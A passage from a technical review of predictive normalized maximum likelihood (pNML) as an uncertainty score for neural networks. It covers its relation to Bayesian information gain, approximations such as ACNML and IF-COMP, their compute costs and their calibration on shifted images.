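Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, approximate pNML without refitting the network. They use influence functions, which estimate how adding one example would change a trained model. Let g be the gradient of the log loss for label y, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Let G be the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the n training inputs. It describes how strongly changes in the weights would alter the model's predictions on those inputs.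 Adding the new input with label y raises the log probability of y by about g′G⁻¹g/n, so the refitted probability is roughly

p(y | x) × (1 + g′G⁻¹g/n).

Summing over the labels gives

K ≈ 1 + (1/n) E[g′G⁻¹g],

where E is the average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If the updates are small, log K is close to K − 1, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

The average simplifies further. The number g′G⁻¹g equals tr(G⁻¹gg′), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of gg′ over the model's own labels is the Fisher information at the new input, F_x. Therefore

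pNML regret ≈ (1/n) tr(G⁻¹F_x).

On the Bayesian side, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, use a Gaussian approximation to the distribution over weights, such as Laplace. If H is its curvature matrix, they show that the expected information gain is approximately ½ log det(I + F_xH⁻¹), which is at most ½ tr(F_xH⁻¹) and close to it when the updates are small. The curvature adds up over the training inputs, so H = nG, and

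expected information gain ≈ (1/2n) tr(G⁻¹F_x).

This is half the approximate pNML regret. For a coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the pNML approximation gives 0.0014 bits, which agrees with the exact regret, while this formula gives 0.0007 bits.

The result has three main conditions:

- Both sides must use the same curvature matrix. A prior adds a term to H, and Ng and colleagues add a damping term to G so that they can invert it, so these additions have to match. Kirsch and Gal's formula also assumes that the curvature does not depend on the label. This is true of logistic regression and of a network's last layer with the other layers fixed. For whole networks, it is a common approximation.
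- The updates must be small. At h = 4, the first-order formula gives a regret of 4 nats in linear regression, when the exact figure is 1.61. With several outputs, the trace and the log determinant can also rank large updates differently.
- Neither side may apply a temperature that the other does not. Ng and colleagues use temperature scaling, because an overconfident network otherwise resists fitting unlikely labels. When they searched for mislabelled training images without this step, the complexity estimate mirrored the log loss and added no new signal.

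Under these conditions, a trigger based on the approximate regret defers the same cases as one based on expected information gain, at any budget. If pNML beats a Laplace approximation in an experiment, the cause may therefore be its temperature or curvature matrix rather than the worst-case principle. A Bayesian could apply the same temperature, which would restore the factor of two.

The relation applies to the scores, not the predicted probabilities. Ng and colleagues write that pNML does not match any standard Bayesian interpretation. The coin is an exception, because pNML's prediction there is Laplace's rule, which is also the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

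### The Jeffreys prior

The original NML, which assigns probabilities to whole sequences, has a closer Bayesian counterpart, a forecaster that uses the Jeffreys prior. This prior gives each parameter value a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of its Fisher information, so it gives more weight to values where small changes in the parameters alter the predictions most. For a coin, these are probabilities of heads near 0 and 1. The resulting forecaster adds half a head and half a tail to the observed counts.

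Over two tosses, the Jeffreys forecaster's largest regret is 1.42 bits, compared with 1.32 for NML. Over 1,000 tosses, it is 5.8 bits, compared with 5.3 for NML and 10 for a uniform prior. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2022) notes that the gap between the Jeffreys forecaster and NML approaches a constant, but that as a percentage it shrinks slowly and is substantial for short sequences. For the coin, the gap comes from sequences that are nearly all heads or all tails. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) reports that Barron and colleagues showed that, for smooth models, a modified Jeffreys prior is asymptotically the best prior for a forecaster that has to average over the models in the class.

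This link does not hold when pNML predicts a single label. To predict the next toss of a coin, pNML adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed tosses, instead of half of each, although the two forecasts converge as the number of tosses grows.

Bondaschi and Gastpar also connect the Bayesian average and NML through a parameter α. For each sequence, their predictor raises the probability under every model to the power α, averages the results using a prior, takes the α-th root and normalizes. At α = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian average. As α grows, the best-fitting model has more influence on the result, and in the limit the predictor is NML.

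With a suitable prior, each predictor in the family is optimal for its own measure of regret, which ranges from the average over sequences at α = 1 to the worst sequence in the limit. The lowest achievable regret at α = 1 is the largest possible mutual information between the parameters and the data. Expected information gain is likewise a mutual information, between the weights and one label. In the limit, the lowest achievable regret is NML's, which *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) identifies with maximal leakage, a quantity also used in privacy research. A Bayesian average can therefore be a minimax solution too, but it protects against the worst model in the class, whereas NML protects against the worst sequence.

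### When no model in the class is right

The usual justification for Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models in the class generated the data, an assumption pNML does not need. Vituri and Feder study an intermediate case, where the true source belongs to a larger set of distributions and may lie outside the learner's class. They measure regret against the model in the class closest to the true source.

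They find that the smallest worst-case regret is about the same as it would be if the source belonged to the class. The difficulty of learning depends mainly on the models the learner competes with, and much less on the range of possible sources. Under regularity conditions, the optimal average over sources also concentrates around the learner's own class. This weakens the argument that a wrong model class calls for something other than Bayesian averaging. But the result concerns regret averaged over the true source's data, while pNML's guarantee holds for every individual label.

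A low regret is also weak evidence that the closest model is good. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses. The best model in the class of coins has θ = 1/2 and loses one bit on every toss, although the sequence is perfectly predictable. The pNML regret on the next toss is 0.0014 bits and the expected information gain is about half that, so neither shows that the class is wrong.

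### Luckiness

pNML has the opposite problem with very flexible models. A regression with more weights than training examples can usually fit any new outcome exactly, which makes K infinite. A classifier that can fit any label has the maximum regret on every input. Ng and colleagues call this the infinity problem and solve it by penalizing refits that move far from the trained model.

Another solution is a luckiness function w(θ), which favours some parameter values over others. Bibas's version of pNML refits the model with this preference included, multiplies each refitted probability by w(θ̂(y)), and normalizes. For linear regression, Bibas uses

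w(θ) = exp(−λ‖θ‖²/2σ²),

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the preference for small ones. This has the same form as a Gaussian prior. pNML can do without a prior for a small model, but a flexible model needs something that plays the same role.

Luckiness changes the prediction as well as its spread. Suppose a model has one weight, y = θx + noise, the squares of its training inputs add up to 9, and λ is 1. Suppose also that ridge regression, which penalizes large weights in the same way, estimates a slope of 2. A Bayesian with the matching Gaussian prior makes the same predictions as ridge regression. At x = 1, the Bayesian predicts 2 and pNML with luckiness predicts 1.78. At x = 10, far from the training data, the Bayesian predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 3.3σ, and pNML with luckiness predicts 9 with a standard deviation of 7.8σ.

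With several weights, the two methods can also rank inputs differently. Suppose two inputs both have a Bayesian standard deviation of 2.24σ, but one is extreme in a direction that the training data cover well and the other lies in a direction that they do not cover at all. Bibas's formulas give the first a standard deviation of nearly 5σ. The second stays at 2.24σ because fitting an unexpected outcome in the uncovered direction requires a large new weight, which the luckiness function penalizes. The regret is also higher for the first input, although a trigger for novel inputs should arguably rank the second higher.

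Bibas tested the method on 50 public regression datasets. Its squared error was lower than ridge regression's on 48 of them, but the median reduction was just under 1%. Its log loss was better than that of both ridge and Bayesian regression on 37 datasets and worse on three, with a median improvement of 0.13. Some of the largest gains came where every method did badly. On a vineyard dataset, the average log loss was 669 for pNML with luckiness and 698 for the Bayesian method. Losses this large mean the outcomes were often dozens of standard deviations from the predictions. Any wider distribution would have scored better there, so these gains are weak evidence that pNML's width is right.

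The clearest improvement came under distribution shift. When Bibas trained the models on red wines and tested them on white ones, the root-mean-square error was 26% lower than ridge regression's. The reduction was between 0.25% and 4% on three other shifted datasets, and there was no reduction on a fifth, which was split at random.

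## How is it computed for a neural network, and what does it cost?

In linear regression, a formula gives the effect of adding one patient without refitting the line. Neural networks have no such formula, so pNML, taken literally, requires retraining the whole network for every possible label of every new input. With a large network, this retraining also makes the regret the same for every input, because the network can fit any label. Practical methods therefore change what pNML computes as well as speeding it up.

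### The cost of exact refitting

Suppose the X-ray model takes a day to train and has two labels. Exact pNML would need two days of training for each scan, or 2,000 days for the 1,000 scans that arrive in one day. With 14 possible findings as labels, it would need 14,000 days for the same scans.

Starting each refit from the trained weights saves time, but every refit still goes through the training set. Zhou and Levine timed this on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor (GPU). Each epoch (one pass through the training data) took 102 seconds per image with VGG16, a common image network, and 359 seconds with a WideResNet, a larger one. An ordinary VGG16 prediction takes 0.0013 seconds. The refits also need the training data wherever the model is in use, which is a problem for a hospital that isn't allowed to share its patients' scans.

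### Networks that can fit any label

Ng and colleagues tested exact retraining on 20 test images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They paired every image with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For each of the 600 pairs, they trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch on the CIFAR-10 training set plus that pair. Each network memorized its extra example and gave the assigned label a probability close to 1.

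K is then about 10 for every image, the regret is about 3.32 bits and each label gets a pNML probability of 0.1. A photograph of a ship that resembles thousands of training images gets the same score as a handwritten 7. This is the discrete form of the infinity problem. The minimax proof still holds, but it doesn't help, because when the genie can fit every label perfectly, the minimax strategy is to assign every label the same probability.

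The remedies limit how the model can be refit. One can let only some of the weights change, stop the refit early, add a prior that favours small weights, or accept only models that still fit the training labels about as well as before. In a logistic regression experiment, Zhou and Levine found that a stronger penalty on large weights made predictions steadily more confident away from the training data.

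Ng and colleagues use a proximal objective, which penalizes departures from the trained network. If θ̂ stands for the trained weights, the refit with label y minimizes

−log p(y | x, θ) + Σ KL_i(θ, θ̂) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term is the log loss on the new example. KL_i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the refitted network's prediction on training input i differs from the original network's, and the sum runs over the training set. The last term penalizes changes to the weights. A label now gets a high probability only if the network can learn it without changing much else.

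Every remedy requires choosing how much freedom to allow. Too much freedom makes the answer uniform again, and too little leaves the original network's prediction unchanged, with a regret of zero. The minimax theory does not determine the right amount, so researchers set it by experiment.

### Deep pNML: fine-tuning the last layers

The most direct approximation is Deep pNML, in which Bibas and colleagues fine-tune part of a trained network for each label. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. To score a new image, they added it to the training set with one of the ten labels and trained for another 10 epochs at a low learning rate. They updated only the last block of layers and the output layer, which together have 37,504 weights. They then recorded the probability of the assigned label and restored the original weights before trying the next label.

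This takes 100 epochs per image, half as many as the original training, although each epoch takes less compute because most of the network is frozen. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 require a million epochs in total.

The restriction prevents the network from fitting every label. Before fine-tuning, it classified 91.8% of the 10,000 test images correctly. After fine-tuning with the correct label, it classified 98.75% correctly but still misclassified 125 images.

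Prediction quality depends on how many layers are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning two layers reduced the average log loss from 0.203 without fine-tuning to 0.173, but fine-tuning all seven raised it to 0.244. Bibas and colleagues also combined the versions with different numbers of fine-tuned layers by taking the highest probability that any version gave each label, then rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1. This gave a slightly lower loss of 0.168 and avoided having to choose the number of layers, but it requires running every version.

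The size of the regret also depends on how the network was trained. For the ResNet-18, it averaged about 15% of its maximum on ordinary test images. For a WideResNet trained without regularization until it fitted its training labels perfectly, the average was 49%, and with random training labels it was 89%. The fine-tuning settings differed too, so the differences can't be attributed to a single cause. A threshold chosen for one network may therefore be useless for another.

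### ACNML: a Gaussian in place of the training data

Most of the work in Deep pNML goes into checking that the refitted network still fits the old examples. Zhou and Levine's amortized CNML (ACNML) replaces those examples with a summary. An exact refit looks for weights that give a high probability both to the new label and to the training labels. Considered as a function of the weights, the second part is the Bayesian posterior, apart from a constant and the choice of prior. SWAG and the Laplace approximation already provide Gaussian stand-ins for that posterior. If q(θ) is such a Gaussian, ACNML finds

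θ̂(y) = the θ that maximizes log p(y | x, θ) + log q(θ).

The second term penalizes moving each weight away from its trained value, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance. If a weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 under q, moving it by 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.5 nats, and moving it by 0.1 adds 50 nats. Weights that the training data barely constrain have larger standard deviations, so moving them the same distance adds a smaller penalty.

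For each label, ACNML starts from the centre of the Gaussian and takes a few gradient steps, which are larger for weakly constrained weights. Zhou and Levine found that 5 steps were often enough with SWAG-D, a version of SWAG that ignores correlations between weights, and 10 with a Laplace approximation. The method then records the label's probability and returns to the centre for the next label. Once it has the Gaussian, it no longer needs the training data, and the computation per prediction does not depend on the number of training examples.

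ACNML and SWAG can use the same Gaussian over a network's weights. SWAG averages predictions over it, while ACNML searches it for the weights that best fit each label. Comparing them is therefore a fairly clean test of pNML's worst-case principle against Bayesian averaging.

The Gaussian's width needs adjusting because SWAG's estimate depends on the learning rate. Zhou and Levine tried five multipliers between 0.25 and 2 and kept the one that let the weights move the most without noticeably worsening accuracy or log loss on validation data. They chose 0.5 for VGG16 and 1.5 for the WideResNet.

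They also prove that, for smooth and convex training losses, the error in the refitted weights shrinks with the square of the number of training examples. Deep networks' losses are not convex, so the proof is only a reason to expect the method to work on large datasets.

*MURAL* (2021) shortens the search further. Its method, meta-NML, treats each refit as a separate learning task and trains the network in advance to adapt quickly to such tasks. A single gradient step per label then approximates the NML probabilities fairly well. *MURAL* applies this to a classifier with only two labels, which detects whether a reinforcement-learning system has reached its goal. Meta-NML saves computation at prediction time but requires a special training phase, so it cannot simply be added to a finished network.

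### A formula for the last layer

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid refitting altogether. They keep every layer except the last one fixed. Those layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the last layer turns the embedding into softmax probabilities. If φ is the embedding of the new image and the rows of Φ are the training embeddings, the leverage is

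h = φ′(Φ′Φ)⁻¹φ.

This is the leverage from the blood-pressure example, with the embedding in place of the patient's age. Let s = h/(1 + h), which runs from 0 for a typical input to 1 for one in a direction that the training data do not cover at all. If p_i is the softmax probability of label i, then

regret = log Σ p_i / (p_i + p_i^s (1 − p_i)), summed over all labels i.

When s is 0, each term equals p_i, so the sum is 1 and the regret is 0. When s is 1, each term is 1/(2 − p_i). The table gives the regret in bits for two labels.

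| Softmax probabilities | h = 0.1 | h = 4 | Uncovered direction (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

For small s, the regret is approximately s × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(−ln p_i) nats, where s measures how unusual the embedding is and the sum measures how uncertain the softmax output is. Bibas and colleagues write that the regret is zero wherever the network is certain. Their formula gives this result only if the training data cover the input's direction at least slightly. In an uncovered direction, the regret approaches 0.58 bits as the network becomes certain.

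The last column also shows that the formula only approximates refitting the last layer. In an uncovered direction, an exact refit could give either label a probability near 1 without changing the layer's other predictions, so K would be 2 and the regret 1 bit. The formula gives lower values because its derivation moves the label's output to a fixed target instead of raising it without limit. The difference affects the scale of the score more than its usefulness for ranking inputs.

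The formula takes one pass through the training images, without their labels, to collect their embeddings and compute (Φ′Φ)⁻¹. Each new image then requires one ordinary prediction and a small matrix calculation. The regret rises with embedding length, and unfamiliar images tended to have shorter embeddings, which would have lowered their scores, so Bibas and colleagues scale all embeddings to length 1. They add no other settings. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they computed the matrix from a smaller set of 30 classes, so the method does not always need the full training set.

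### IF-COMP: estimating the refit from curvature

The last-layer formula doesn't account for how the rest of the network might adapt. Ng and colleagues' IF-COMP includes all the layers. It replaces each refit with the influence-function estimate given in the comparison with Bayesian uncertainty, p(y | x) × (1 + g′G⁻¹g/n), where g is the gradient for label y.

The Fisher information matrix, G, is the difficult part because of its size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so G has over 100 trillion entries. IF-COMP uses an approximation called EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent and describes each one by two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients that come back to it. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and its part of G has 69 billion entries. EKFAC replaces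 these with two 512-by-512 matrices and one more number per weight, for a total of three numbers per weight.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Multiply the network's raw outputs by a constant β, as in temperature scaling.
2. Go through the training set once to estimate the two small matrices for each layer, and find their eigenvectors, which give a new set of axes for the weights.
3. Go through the training set again to measure how large the gradients are along each axis.
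4. For a new input, compute the gradient for every label, divide it along each axis by the typical size found in step 3, and add up the squares. This gives g′G⁻¹g.
5. Raise each label's probability according to the formula and divide by the total.

Suppose the X-ray model gives "disease" a probability of 0.9 and "no finding" 0.1, and the values of g′G⁻¹g/n are 0.02 and 1.62. After refitting, the estimated probabilities are 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 and 0.1 × 2.62 = 0.262. These sum to K = 1.18, so the regret is 0.24 bits and the pNML probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22.

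Two settings, α and β, control the result. The weight α multiplies the influence terms, and the user can change it afterwards without repeating the calculation. The user has to choose β beforehand, and in Ng and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar images the best value ranged from 0.001 for CIFAR-10 to 1 for CIFAR-100 and 2 for MNIST. They chose these values with a separate set of unfamiliar images, and for their calibration experiments they tuned the settings on artificially altered images. A hospital would likewise need examples of the kind of shift it expects, although the appeal of pNML is that it makes no assumptions about new inputs.

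### How close are the estimates to real refits?

Exact retraining gives every image the same score, so it cannot serve as a reference for the approximations. Ng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 with their proximal objective, including the temperature. They did this for 60 images with ten labels each, as many as before, and compared the resulting regrets with the estimates.

On the 20 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between IF-COMP's estimates and the fine-tuned results was 0.928. With only 20 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.97. The correlation was similar on the CIFAR-100 images and much weaker on the MNIST digits, which look least like the training photographs. On all three sets, IF-COMP had a higher correlation than the other methods tested, including ACNML.

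The reference shares IF-COMP's restrictions and its temperature, so the experiment tests only the shortcut of estimating a refit from a gradient, not whether the restricted refit is a good substitute for pNML. The weak result on digits is a concern because a trigger most needs to catch unfamiliar inputs. But each correlation describes only the order of images within one set, so the estimates could rank the digits wrongly among themselves and still rank them all above the photographs.

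A gradient approximates large changes poorly, which may explain the weakness. If a label has a probability of 0.1 and g′G⁻¹g/n is 16, the estimated probability after refitting is 1.7, which is impossible. Dividing by K still gives valid pNML probabilities, but the regret can exceed its theoretical maximum.

Zhou and Levine compared ACNML with direct fine-tuning, the method it approximates, on 1,000 MNIST digits. ACNML gave a higher K for almost every digit, which means that the Gaussian constrained the network less than the training data did. Its predictions were therefore more cautious than those from direct fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on rotated digits.

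Direct fine-tuning was an unsteady reference because the probability of the assigned label sometimes rose and fell during the five epochs, so the result depended on when training stopped. When Zhou and Levine used the highest probability from the last epoch instead of the final probability, the predictions became less confident, though still more confident than ACNML's. For deep networks, "the pNML regret" therefore refers to a family of related scores, and two implementations may give different scores for the same input.

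### Seconds per image

ACNML took 0.37 seconds per image with VGG16, about 285 times slower than an ordinary prediction (0.0013 seconds) and 275 times faster than a single epoch of direct fine-tuning (102 seconds). With ten labels and five steps per label, it computes 50 gradients, each taking about as much work as three predictions.

IF-COMP computes one gradient per label. With ResNet-18, Ng and colleagues found that it took 0.016 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-100. ACNML took 0.23 and 2.34 seconds on the same GPU, or 12 to 15 times as long. On a much smaller network for digits, IF-COMP was 7 times faster than ACNML. On the photographs, IF-COMP spent most of its time applying the curvature matrix, since computing the gradients and their sizes alone took about a fifth as long.

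Timings from different papers can't be compared directly. Dividing Zhou and Levine's 0.37 seconds by Ng and colleagues' 0.016 gives a 23-fold speedup for IF-COMP on CIFAR-10, but the speedup was 15-fold when both methods ran on the same machine. Zhou and Levine used VGG16 on an older GPU and processed one image at a time. Ng and colleagues used a different network on a newer GPU and processed images in batches.

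The number of labels affects running time more than the choice of GPU does. Going from the 10 labels of CIFAR-10 to the 100 of CIFAR-100 made IF-COMP 12 times slower and ACNML 10 times slower. ACNML also ran out of memory, so Ng and colleagues had to process the images one by one. If the trend continued to 1,000 labels, IF-COMP would need about 2 seconds for a small photograph and ACNML more than 20. With text, there are far too many possible answers to try each one.

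Skipping the unlikely labels would save time but remove the main difference between pNML and softmax confidence, because pNML measures how easily the network could have learned the labels to which it now assigns low probability. In the X-ray example, K exceeds 1 by 0.18, and 0.162 of this comes from "no finding", which has a probability of only 0.1.

The last-layer formula avoids most of this computation. With an embedding of 512 numbers, computing the leverage takes about 262,000 multiplications, while making the prediction takes hundreds of millions. Summing over the labels adds very little computation, even with 1,000 labels.

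Based on the measured times with ten labels, 1,000 images a day would take about 16 seconds with IF-COMP and 6 minutes with ACNML. X-rays are much larger than CIFAR photographs and would take longer, but a hospital could probably use either method. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one. IF-COMP's average time is within that limit for 10 labels but not for 100.

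### Comparison with ensembles and Bayesian methods

A deep ensemble multiplies both memory and computation by the number of networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports diminishing returns beyond five networks. If one network takes 200 epochs to train, training four more takes another 800, whereas IF-COMP's preparation takes two passes through the data. At prediction time, however, IF-COMP needs more computation than the ensemble. With ten labels, it needs ten gradients, which take about as much work as 30 predictions, plus the curvature calculation, while an ensemble of five networks needs only five predictions.

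Bayesian neural networks do not necessarily take less time to train than an ensemble. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) trained models of the forces between atoms on one GPU. On the larger dataset, an ensemble of five took 1.3 hours, and two kinds of Bayesian network took 0.9 and 1.2 hours. The ensemble's clearest advantage was at prediction time, because the Bayesian networks have to draw many samples for each input.

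Even an ensemble can be too demanding for small devices. *UfM* (2026) measured the time, energy and memory needed to estimate distances from camera images on an embedded computer. With ten networks, the uncertainty estimate accounted for about 90% of each, as expected when nine of the ten networks are there only to measure disagreement.

Several methods are designed to provide an ensemble using roughly the resources of one network. BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix among all members and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a 512-by-512 layer and four members, separate networks store 1,048,576 weights, while BatchEnsemble stores 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single network. A GPU can compute all the members' predictions in one batch, but the total arithmetic still grows with the number of members.

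The ensemble members may be too similar to be useful. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri et al., 2026) compared a BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, both trained on CIFAR-10. On heavily corrupted images, disagreement among the members was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network overall. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the weakness may depend on scale. According to the review, snapshot ensembles, which save several versions of a network during one training run, have a similar problem because the versions remain close to one another.

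Last-layer Laplace is the closest alternative to the last-layer pNML formula. Both start from a trained network, go through the training data once and add a small matrix calculation to each prediction, so computation is not a reason to prefer either one. With 512 features and ten labels, the last layer has 5,120 weights, whose full covariance matrix has 26 million entries. Factoring the matrix as EKFAC does reduces this to about 262,000. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of factoring to save memory in its Laplace approximation. Laplace gives more weight to training examples on which the network is unsure, while the pNML formula weights them all equally.

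The table compares the methods for a classifier with L labels. "Prediction" means one ordinary pass of an input through the network.

| Method | Preparation after training one network | Work per new input | Extra memory | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 1 prediction | None | Outputs |
| Deep pNML | None | L fine-tuning runs of about 10 epochs | The training set | Weights, and training data at all times |
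| ACNML | Fitting a Gaussian to the weights | 5 to 10 gradient steps for each label | At least one number per weight | Weights; training data once |
| Last-layer pNML | 1 pass through the training inputs | 1 prediction and a small matrix calculation | One matrix | Embeddings and outputs; training inputs once |
| IF-COMP | 2 passes through the training inputs | 1 gradient for each label, and the curvature calculation | About three numbers per weight in a square layer | Weights; training inputs once; examples for tuning |
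| Deep ensemble of five | Training 4 more networks | 5 predictions | 4 more networks | Control of training |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network was trained with dropout | Many predictions (30 in Ng and colleagues' tests) | None | A network with dropout layers |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 pass through the training inputs | 1 prediction and a small matrix calculation | One or two matrices | Embeddings and outputs; training inputs once |
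| BatchEnsemble | Not possible; needs its own training run | 1 batch containing every member | Two short lists per layer and member | Control of training |

Some methods also take more effort to code and test than others. The *probly* software package (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) converts an existing model by inserting random layers or by duplicating parts of it to form an ensemble. ACNML and IF-COMP need access to gradients throughout the network and a way to handle each type of layer. IF-COMP, for example, uses a cruder approximation for layers that normalize their inputs.

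The cheapest method depends mostly on who trained the network and how often it will be used. A company that trains its own small classifier and runs it millions of times a day would spend less on an ensemble than on IF-COMP, because it pays for the extra training only once. A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot train four more for an ensemble. If the vendor supplies the weights and a summary of the training data, such as ACNML's Gaussian or IF-COMP's curvature matrices, the hospital can compute a pNML score without the original scans. If the vendor offers only an online service that returns probabilities, the hospital can use softmax confidence but none of the four pNML methods.

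## Are its probabilities calibrated when the data shift?

If a hospital sets its deferral threshold by Chow's rule, predictions with a stated 5% chance of error need to be wrong about 5% of the time, even after the hospital buys a new scanner. Two papers test whether approximate pNML probabilities stay calibrated as images become less like the training data. In both, the pNML method had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than an ensemble and several Bayesian approximations on badly distorted images, but no consistent advantage on clean or nearly clean ones. Some of the gain on distorted images probably comes from lowering confidence in every prediction, which adjusting a temperature setting can also do.

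### Rotated digits

In their first test of ACNML, Zhou and Levine trained a small network on upright handwritten digits from MNIST and evaluated it on digits rotated by increasing amounts. They obtained the Gaussian that ACNML needs from Bayes by Backprop, which learns an average and a spread for each weight during training. They compared ACNML with the ordinary network, Bayesian averaging over the same Gaussian, and direct fine-tuning on the training data with each possible label.

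At large rotations, ACNML had the lowest ECE and the best Brier score. On upright and slightly rotated digits, its ECE was higher than the other methods' because it was underconfident, even though the network rarely misclassified those digits.

Direct fine-tuning, the method that ACNML approximates, was also better calibrated than the ordinary network on rotated digits, but at the largest rotations it was less well calibrated than ACNML, which is more cautious. The version of fine-tuning that uses each label's highest probability from the last epoch was more cautious than the standard version and better calibrated on strongly rotated digits. In this experiment, more cautious methods were better calibrated under severe shift, even when the extra caution came from a looser approximation to pNML.

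### Corrupted photographs

The second test used CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and similar defects to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Zhou and Levine used 15 kinds of corruption and compared ACNML with SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and KFAC-Laplace, a Laplace approximation that factors the curvature of each layer much as EKFAC does. On the more severe corruptions, ACNML had a much lower ECE than the other methods. Its Brier score and log loss were about equal to the best of theirs or slightly better. All the methods had similar accuracy, though the ensemble's was slightly higher.

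The table gives the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images. SWA is the single network at the centre of SWAG's Gaussian.

| Method | VGG16 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| SWA | 0.0430 | 0.0099 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.0366 | 0.0080 |
| SWAG-D | 0.0284 | 0.0042 |
| ACNML with SWAG-D's Gaussian | 0.0115 | 0.0122 |
| KFAC-Laplace | 0.0097 | 0.0111 |
| ACNML with KFAC-Laplace's Gaussian | 0.0361 | – |
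| Ensemble | 0.0148 | 0.0068 |

Replacing Bayesian averaging with ACNML, while keeping the same Gaussian, cut the ECE by more than half in one case (0.0284 to 0.0115) and roughly tripled or quadrupled it in the other two. ACNML lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but harms a well-calibrated one. These errors are all small, with the largest about four percentage points. But the harm could be greater with newer image models, which Hekler and colleagues found to be already underconfident on familiar data.

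On severe corruptions, ACNML beat SWAG-D, which does Bayesian averaging over the same Gaussian. But Zhou and Levine had made ACNML as cautious as its results on clean validation images allowed, and they describe no similar adjustment for SWAG-D. They include a temperature-scaled network only in the clean-image results, with figures taken from an earlier paper, so we don't know whether a temperature chosen by the same rule would have done as well as ACNML on corrupted images.

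### IF-COMP against thirty networks

Ng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C test with a ResNet-18, an ensemble of 30 networks and 19 kinds of corruption. They sorted the predictions by confidence into 20 groups of equal size, calculated the ECE for each corruption, and took the median at each severity.

| Severity | Result for IF-COMP |
|---|---|
| 1 | About the same as the other methods |
| 2 | Behind the ensemble, ahead of the rest |
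| 3 to 5 | Lowest ECE of all the methods, including the ensemble and ACNML |

On pixelated images, IF-COMP and ACNML were about equally well calibrated at low confidence, but IF-COMP was better calibrated at high confidence. That matters for deferral, because the confident predictions are the ones a model doesn't pass to a human. At the highest severity, every method was much worse calibrated than on milder corruptions.

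IF-COMP's calibration benefited somewhat from tuning on separate distorted images, which gave a temperature of 1.5 and an influence weight α of 0.15. The best α rose with the severity of the distortion, reaching about 0.3 at severity 5, twice the tuned value. If the influence terms fully captured how unreliable the network becomes, a single α would suit every severity. Because they don't, a hospital would have to guess how severe the shift will be in order to choose α. Ng and colleagues present this dependence on severity as an advantage, because users can choose which kind of image to favour, and accuracy hardly changes unless α exceeds 0.5.

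Both papers compare their own method with baselines that they ran or tuned themselves, on photographs 32 pixels wide. Ng and colleagues' experiment is also an independent check on ACNML, which they found to be a strong baseline even though they were promoting a rival method. No other group appears to have published a test of IF-COMP's calibration. In *When to trust an AI model*, an MIT news article about IF-COMP, Zewe gives the example of a scan that might show fluid around the lungs and writes that the method can be applied to the huge models increasingly used in health care. The experiments included no medical images and no network larger than a ResNet-18.

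### A benchmark for accuracy under shift

Bibas also tested pNML under distribution shift, using linear regression with a luckiness function. The 26% improvement over ridge regression on white wines came from these tests. The other shifts were from Parkinson's patients under 60 to older patients, from forest fires before September to later fires, and from fertility data on people under 36 to data on older people.

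These results provide little evidence about calibration, because the benchmark scores only the central prediction, not the stated uncertainty. Most of the differences are also small compared with the noise. On the forest fires data, the root-mean-square error was 81.9 for pNML with luckiness and 82.3 for ridge regression, each with a margin of about ±36. The difference was much clearer on the wine data, with errors of 0.73 for pNML with luckiness and 0.99 for ridge regression. But an earlier method by Tripuraneni and Mackey, which also adjusts its prediction to the test input, reached 0.77, so it achieved about 85% of the same gain over ridge regression without pNML.

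### The ensemble's record

Ensembles became the baseline that new methods try to beat largely because of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). In it, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared common uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data while making the test data less and less like the training data. For images, they used 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, which gives 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For the advertising task, which was to predict clicks, they replaced some of the categories in the data with random ones.

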